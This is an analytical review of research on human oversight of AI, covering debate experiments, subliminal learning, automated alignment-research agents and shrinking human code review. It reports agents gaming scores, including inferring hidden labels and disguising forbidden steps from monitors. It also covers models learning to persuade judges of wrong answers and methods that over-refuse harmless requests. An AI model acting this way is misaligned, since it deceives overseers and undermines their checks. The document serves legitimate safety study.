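Giving people more information does not reliably help them judge AI outputs. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters who saw an AI assistant's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong. Showing raters two outputs with contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem.

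Recchia and colleagues also describe a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when it was better. That is discouraging for a developer who wants the highest average accuracy, but one who wants to discover what the AI gets wrong might still accept a lower average in return for the 72 corrections.

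These experiments lasted about an hour, but overseers may work with the same system for years. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, yet they must take over when it fails. An engineer who has approved 500 sound repairs in a row is out of practice at finding faults when one finally appears. Unlike automation bias, which can be present on an engineer's first day, this loss of skill develops over time, so a brief test of new raters would miss it.

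### How approval could become a training signal

These problems come together in the loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which the approvals of tired reviewers shape training. Their paper argues for a position and does not test the loop. The evidence they cite is stronger for some steps than for others:

1. Reviewers stop looking closely. Developers who use coding agents describe "approval fatigue" and growing distance from the code they review. Decades of research on automation found similar effects in other jobs.
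2. They approve work that looks good. Studies have found users taking a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.
3. Their approvals affect training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they evaluate agents by how often users complete tasks or express disapproval. It is less clear how often the approval of a tired user at work becomes a reward.
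4. Training makes the work easier to approve. Users prefer and trust models that agree with them. Wen and colleagues' experiment is the closest test of this step, with the doubts about its training already described.

Nobody has followed one model and its reviewers through all four steps. The loop also depends on human approval being the reward, so it breaks if a developer scores repairs with tests or an AI judge instead, although an AI judge may also favour fluent work.

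One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act and may take many steps at once. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. They reasonably question the comparison with search engines, but much of their evidence that people are struggling now consists of self-reports, and that evidence cannot show whether people will adapt.

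Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and records to solve the problem, but point out that a tired reviewer has to read the explanation too, and may trust the system more just because it offers one. They recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, work in shifts, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses several planted bugs, her employer learns that her approvals are weak evidence that the output is correct, whatever the approval rate. These measures have drawbacks, since users may dislike systems that slow them down, and monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

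### AI critiques and debate

Scalable oversight is the main technical response to weak human judgement. It covers methods that help people judge work too long or too hard to judge unaided. In another line of research, weak-to-strong supervision, researchers study whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels.

The simplest kind of help is a critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out faults in code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than contractors reviewing the code. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported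 fewer imaginary ones, so the people mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance has not tested it against subtle, misleading errors.

A critic could also mislead the rater. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaws. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer assigned to it. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF, where the rater hears only the model's case.

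Early results were promising when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges were right 88% of the time with AI debaters, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Later studies found that debate was less reliable when the debaters had no private information. Someone reviewing a coding assistant's work can usually read the program, so she more often lacks time or skill than access.

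### Recent tests of debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who had no text to consult. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Across the experiments, 507 people each judged one exchange. About half of them began with the wrong general belief about the topic.

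With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started unusually low. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Debate therefore seems to have led some people to correct their mistakes, but left the group not much more accurate than chance.

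Combining judgements, or selecting the confident ones, improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues counted votes by group, accuracy after a debate was 62.5%, up from 43.1%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all the judges in that analysis. A developer could therefore train on only the confident judgements, but a high threshold would exclude most of the ratings it paid for.

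The title's contrast between people and AI also needs qualifying. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. It made little difference to most of the others. People improved more than the AI judges, but from a much lower level. When the researchers had not instructed them to hold a particular belief, the five commercial models were right between 79% and 96% of the time after a debate. They may have learned the facts in training, which would not help with a question whose answer nobody has written down yet.

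Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters to use rhetorical tricks, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI debaters accuse different suspects in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies, or repeat an early claim so that it dominated the case. Sometimes the altered side accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

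The alterations moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques were similar, but none was significant by itself. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the biased side. Those who did chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so noticing the bias may have helped. People who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations.

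Liu and colleagues also found that people were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. The main result does not have this problem because the researchers altered both sides of every story. It probably overstates the effect of an average rhetorical trick, since they kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. Because they instructed the debaters to use the tricks, the study does not show whether training would teach a debater to use them.

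In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with an AI judge rather than a human one. A Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker Gemini model read each solution and critique and gave eight verdicts. For example, if six of the eight favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a comparison run, the judge saw only the solution.

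Without the critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its real accuracy peaked early at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%. The lasting improvement matters more than the extra two points, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

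The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, which they chose by watching how the game developed. But the limits also kept critics from explaining complicated faults fully. The researchers think debate training will probably end in exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the players.

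Better debaters may not be enough to keep oversight effective as the gap in strength between system and judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested oversight in four games, including debate. At a given gap in strength, oversight was most successful in debate, but its success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

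### What reading the data cannot reveal

Critiques and debate help people find faults that are visible in an output. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed that a model can pick up a trait from data in which a reader would see nothing wrong.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Models trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same effect occurred when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

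The effect did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models, probably because it depends on the two models starting with almost the same parameters. When the student learns to imitate the teacher on any material, its parameters move towards the teacher's, and this can change its behaviour on other subjects. A careful person could not decode anything about owls from the numbers.

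The finding matters because developers often train a model on the output of an earlier version, as DeepSeek did with R1. No one has reported that R1 acquired a hidden trait this way, but filtering the examples for correctness would not have ruled it out. A developer would need to know which model produced the data and what it was like, then test the new model's behaviour.

### Replacing people, assisting them, or changing their role

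Replacing human raters with an AI judge or a program is reasonable for questions on which it is more accurate than they are and its mistakes are unlikely to do much harm. Accuracy alone is not enough, because training can exploit an AI judge too, as Kenton and colleagues' comparison run showed. It is also hard to establish accuracy without people. Even the evidence that hurried raters fail relies on the judgement of people who had no time limit. Three to five such people settled each correct answer in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and people without a time limit also wrote the full tests for the programs.

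Developers could keep the raters and assist them. The evidence from the experiments is stronger for help that exposes a disagreement or a specific fault than for help that gives people a verdict. The developer of a coding assistant, for example, might show the reviewer an objection to the assistant's repair along with a test that demonstrates the fault, so that she can run the test instead of deciding which argument sounds better. Human accuracy has improved only modestly where judges had nothing to check the arguments against, so a developer would have to measure whether the help works for its own reviewers and kind of code.

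The remaining option is to move people to work where their judgement is more useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* includes an analysis that assigned people only the cases where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. Doing this in training would save time but miss errors the model was confident about, so people would also need to check a random sample of the other cases. They could spend an hour on each of those cases instead of three minutes, trace where training data came from, plant faults to test the AI judge, and decide what to do when a check fails.

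This fits the evidence better than keeping every human rating or dropping them all, because people did worst when they had to judge persuasive work quickly. Bainbridge's irony still applies, since an engineer who stops judging ordinary repairs will get worse at recognising a bad one unless she keeps practising. She also needs enough time for the harder cases, and that time is difficult to protect when developers already have review backlogs.

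## Studies in which AI agents did the alignment research

Besides judging outputs, people have to devise and test training methods to stop a model from deceiving users or giving in to them. In 2026, three projects gave much of this work to automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and score their own experiments. On problems with a numerical score, the agents outperformed the human researchers they were compared with, and starting from a human idea did not improve their results. But people had chosen the problems and built most of the scores, and those choices seem to have mattered more than the ideas.

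### Weak-to-strong supervision

One of the projects studied weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. For example, a trainee programmer might grade a coding assistant's bug fixes and get some grades wrong, even though the assistant has the potential to become an expert. If the assistant learns to reproduce the grades exactly, it also learns the mistakes. But it may do better than the trainee, because it already knows a lot about code and may need the grades only to find out what the task is.

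Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. Both the ceiling and the student's score depend on correct labels, so researchers can calculate the PGR only for questions that somebody can already answer.

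### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chat replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace, and could share findings with the others on a forum and query a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces.

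Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents recovered 97% after five more days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the example above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

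The agents had several advantages in this comparison. They worked far more hours than two people could in a week, and they could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also submit as many sets of predictions as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to guide their search, so some of the 97% may reflect luck on that particular test.

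Results on other data are better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and code, changing only the settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code, still twice the human baseline. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much weaker for code.

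The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based partly on the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. It then corrects the labels, trains the student and repeats. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise, because the signal from the student was too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting it was too simple. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it is one that recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the 97% method would do on a production model.

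### Two findings about human direction

The researchers had given each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internal workings and another change how much weight the training gave to different examples. A second team of nine agents, which received no such suggestions, soon settled on the same few approaches and progressed more slowly, though it still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers.

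This comparison is evidence that some direction helps, but it covers only one team of each kind. The suggestions also contained little expertise. Their main effect was to stop nine copies of the same model from doing the same thing, which randomly chosen topics might also have done. Asking Claude to write many specific ideas in advance was not a good substitute, because the ideas clustered around a few approaches and many that sounded sensible failed in practice.

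During development, agents did worse when the researchers gave them more detailed direction in the form of a fixed sequence: propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyse the results. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, the sequence led to full training anyway, whereas agents with no set procedure ran a small experiment first. The researchers did not confirm this finding at full scale.

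In *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role people had played in the study. On that view, agents that could choose good directions themselves would no longer need people at all. But people also chose the problem, built a test with known answers, and found out when agents were gaming it.

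### Ten alignment failures

A second study, published in August 2026, tested whether agents need people to choose their direction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. The agents worked on one failure at a time, as follows:

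1. Four agents search the published research and write a shared survey of methods.
2. Five AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the survey and each other's results, and each picks a method to try.
3. The AAR writes a short paper explaining the method. It cannot change the paper after seeing the result.
4. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a stronger model's output. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
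5. The method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scores the model and posts the result for all five AARs to see. The AAR then starts again, for up to 48 hours.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from a baseline of 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that brings no improvement on one benchmark gets a total of zero, so methods had to work on every benchmark to score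 well.

| Failure | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas submitted | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 | 0.0* |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7* |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 | 3.5* |
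| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | none | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

\* No human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

The improvements carried over to new tests. For each failure, the model trained with the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers then tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target while another grades the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

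The audits also suggest that the score predicted audit results less well among the top-ranked methods. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced it to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method improved the audit score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. The benchmarks may have been too limited to guide further improvement, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know which, since they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

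The training probably also made the models worse at following instructions, which the check on general abilities mostly missed. The check covered university-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and it generally detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be noise by itself, but ten out of ten are unlikely to be chance. A coding assistant that lies less may be no closer to the intended goal if it also ignores more of its user's instructions.

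Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real model development. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model, but the agent had chosen its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The audit also covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training.

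### Thirty human ideas

For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. All 28 had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method for the same benchmarks. The study's staff then implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times.

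The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour each, five agents cost about $128 over that time, not counting the chips used for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for one idea.

Several features of the comparison favoured the agents:

- The researchers could not revise their ideas. Under the geometric mean, an otherwise good method that failed on one benchmark scored zero, and its author never got to repair it. An agent saw its score on each benchmark and could try again.
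- The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Suppose that 150 methods each really close 50% of the gap, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of them will appear to close about 58%.
- The comparison used the benchmarks the agents had been working to improve, so it does not show whose methods worked better on new tests.

Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, makes another uneven comparison. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method is about 20% better.

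Noise alone could not produce the larger gaps, and the agents' methods held up on new tests. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

### Runs that started from a human idea

Chen and colleagues ran a further experiment to address the problem that people could not revise their ideas. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures and models, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups of runs finished with similar scores.

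This is evidence against a common assumption about research. If the human ideas had contained something valuable that the agents could not find themselves, the runs that began with those ideas should have done better, since the agents had plenty of time to correct any practical mistakes in the proposals.

However, the agents in both groups could read the survey of methods published by human researchers, and they relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposed methods used a technique based on a 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues state that the experiment tests only whether a run does better when a person picks its starting point, not whether human ideas help. An agent that has read the literature may gain little from one more idea from someone who has read the same papers. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centred on training the model to give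 the answer it would have given without pressure to lie.

The effect of the starting point also wore off. In an additional test on jailbreaks, the researchers ran seven teams with no human idea, seven with one shared idea, and seven with a different idea for each of the five agents. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. All the teams later concentrated on much the same approach, so their similar final scores are not surprising. The test shows that a suggestion at the start has little lasting influence on a long search, but it didn't cover what would happen if a senior researcher looked at the results every few hours and redirected the work.

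This may also explain why varied starting points helped in April but not in August. The April suggestions, unlike those in August, kept the agents' approaches different for much of the run. But the August agents also used a newer model and could draw on the survey, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference was responsible.

Models with similar scores can also behave differently. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without a rule that agents could train a model only if an AI judge considered the method original enough. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% of the gap with or without the rule, but the one found under the rule was much safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the rule led to a higher score but a worse audit result. The comparison between human-started and self-directed runs used only the score, so it could have missed such differences in either direction.

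Each failure also had only one to seven runs of each kind, so differences of a few points would be hard to detect. For the seven failures compared, the study supports the conclusion that a developer need not pay an experienced researcher for a starting idea. It gives much less support to the broader claim that agents can do without human guidance.

### The choices people had already made

People guided every run by defining the score, even when they offered no ideas. They decided which ten behaviours counted as failures and which benchmarks measured them. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers to check that the labels were right and the questions produced the behaviour being tested.

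Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered. They gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of the usual set. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and transferred well to a second, but it closed only 2% of the gap on a third and made the model worse on a fourth (−12%). They then ran three larger teams on jailbreaks, each with a different single benchmark. All three teams improved results on the benchmark they were given, but their best methods made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

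Some of these methods worked by making the model refuse more requests. A model that refuses everything looks very safe on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests. When twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once, their highest-scoring attempt earned 48 points. The researchers rejected it under their rules because it refused harmless requests too often, and the best attempt that passed earned 22. They had included this rule because they foresaw that a model could score highly by refusing requests without being what anyone wanted.

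The third project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), was published in March 2026 and gave its agent more of the measurement to do. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and guesses which other requests might produce it. It writes harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and sets some aside for testing. It then trains the model on the rest, mixed with ordinary examples so that the model keeps its other skills, and adjusts the mixture after each attempt. People still supply the first example or the tool that finds it, describe the correct behaviour, and set the limits, which in these experiments were a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

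A3 reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak in a model with 7 billion parameters. The trained model failed on 5.3% of the harder sycophancy test cases the agent had written and set aside, while its sycophancy rate on an independent benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the difference is a reason not to rely on a test written by the same agent that wrote the training examples. Zhang and colleagues had less success with Llama 3.1, which forgot other skills so easily that the agent made 85% of the training mixture ordinary examples.

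### Agents that gamed the score

Some agents looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the April study, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and had the student choose that answer without using the teacher. Others ran code to see whether it worked, or changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct labels from how the score changed. The researchers found and disqualified these entries, but they had predicted none of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

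The August study had stricter rules and a systematic search for violations. AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In the rest, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would miss it, or did both. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

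The 2.4% is a minimum because it counts only what the monitors caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and often stated their intentions in their reasoning. A more determined agent could leave those statements out. Planting known violations among the records, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for testing human reviewers, would better show how many the monitors miss.

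### Research that no benchmark can score

Both studies used problems with a clear numerical result, which much alignment research lacks. No benchmark can show whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, for example, or whether a test covers the dangers that matter. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks "fuzzy", meaning that they lack clear criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. They argue that automating this work could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment and lead a developer to release a dangerous system, even if no agent were trying to sabotage the research.

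They give four reasons to expect more trouble from agents than from human researchers:

1. Optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a set of reports contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Of the 50 errors that remain, 45 are subtle. If training then rewards the reports that passed, it teaches the agents to make errors of that kind.
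2. Agents may make mistakes unlike those of people, so a reviewer's experience of human error is less useful.
3. Agents may rely on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
4. Agents that share parameters, data and training may make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would help little, as with human raters who share a weakness.

The paper reports no experiment, but some of the August findings fit its argument. The agents working on each failure mostly converged on one kind of method. The same model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. Benchmarks and audits provided a separate check in that study, but a fuzzy task would have no equivalent.

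Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about the large part of alignment research that consists of ordinary experiments, because people have a fairly good record of evaluating ordinary science. He expects other kinds to be harder to evaluate. The April researchers' experience supports the hopeful part of his view, since they spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. The researchers also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

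Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Another version of their paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which fits the evidence better. It also notes that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, that nobody tested whether the improvements survive further RL, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. All three projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, but they released their code, so other groups can repeat the experiments.

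Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably before depending on them. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will make this possible by letting agents learn from imperfect human judgements about work such as planning a research project. To check whether this had worked, a developer would need research plans whose quality it already knew. The April study had correct labels to check against. For research plans, the nearest equivalent is the judgement of people who have had time to examine them and, where possible, to see how the research turned out.

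## What the laboratories' own data show about the remaining human work

In late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at the leading laboratories and run many of the experiments. People still set research priorities, check results, and decide whether to continue a run or release a model, but they probably read a shrinking share of what the systems produce. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and some of it relies on ratings by their own models.

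| Human role | What AI systems now do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Suggest experiments and next steps within a project | Set research priorities and decide which results to pursue |
| Supplying examples | Write much of the training material | Supply examples of specialist work |
| Judging outputs | Score attempts during training, as ordinary programs also do | Rate some answers; write the instructions and tests behind the scores |
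| Checking results | Review code and monitor other agents | Review part of the code and the cases that monitors escalate |
| Stopping a run or release | Block individual actions by agents | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

### Code and the people who review it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

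People have struggled to review code at that pace. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, though it gives no figure for the backlog. A Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. After testing this reviewer on past changes, Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site, claude.ai.

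That estimate covers only faults that got past the existing checks, so it shows what the automated reviewer adds to those checks but not whether it could replace them. Suppose 100 faults enter the code and the existing checks stop 80. If the reviewer catches a third of the remaining 20, about 13 reach users instead of 20. If it worked alone and caught a third of all 100, about 67 would reach users.

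The most detailed measurement from outside the AI laboratories comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month.

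The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% by the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

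These figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, because there were so many more of them. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it may mean that much of the lost review was unnecessary. They caution that these measures miss many defects, such as security holes that nobody has found yet.

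Open-source AI projects have changed in a similar way. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the rate for changes with detectable AI use was 36% of the overall rate in early 2024. For other changes it was 46%, although people still reviewed about 80% of these other changes. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code or less attention, so the decline suggests weaker review but doesn't prove it. The accounts that submitted the most changes, at least 300 in a quarter, got the least scrutiny. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026.

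In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI help, open-source projects usually closed it without any explicit review.

A person can also approve code without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They note that no leading laboratory publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. They propose "comprehension audits", in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can. The proposal still needs a trial at a laboratory.

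### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

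Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a small improvement could have raised them all to that level. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a sample of the records themselves.

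The index measures who does the work, not who controls it. Under Anthropic's definition of "leads", a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the person to understand the output.

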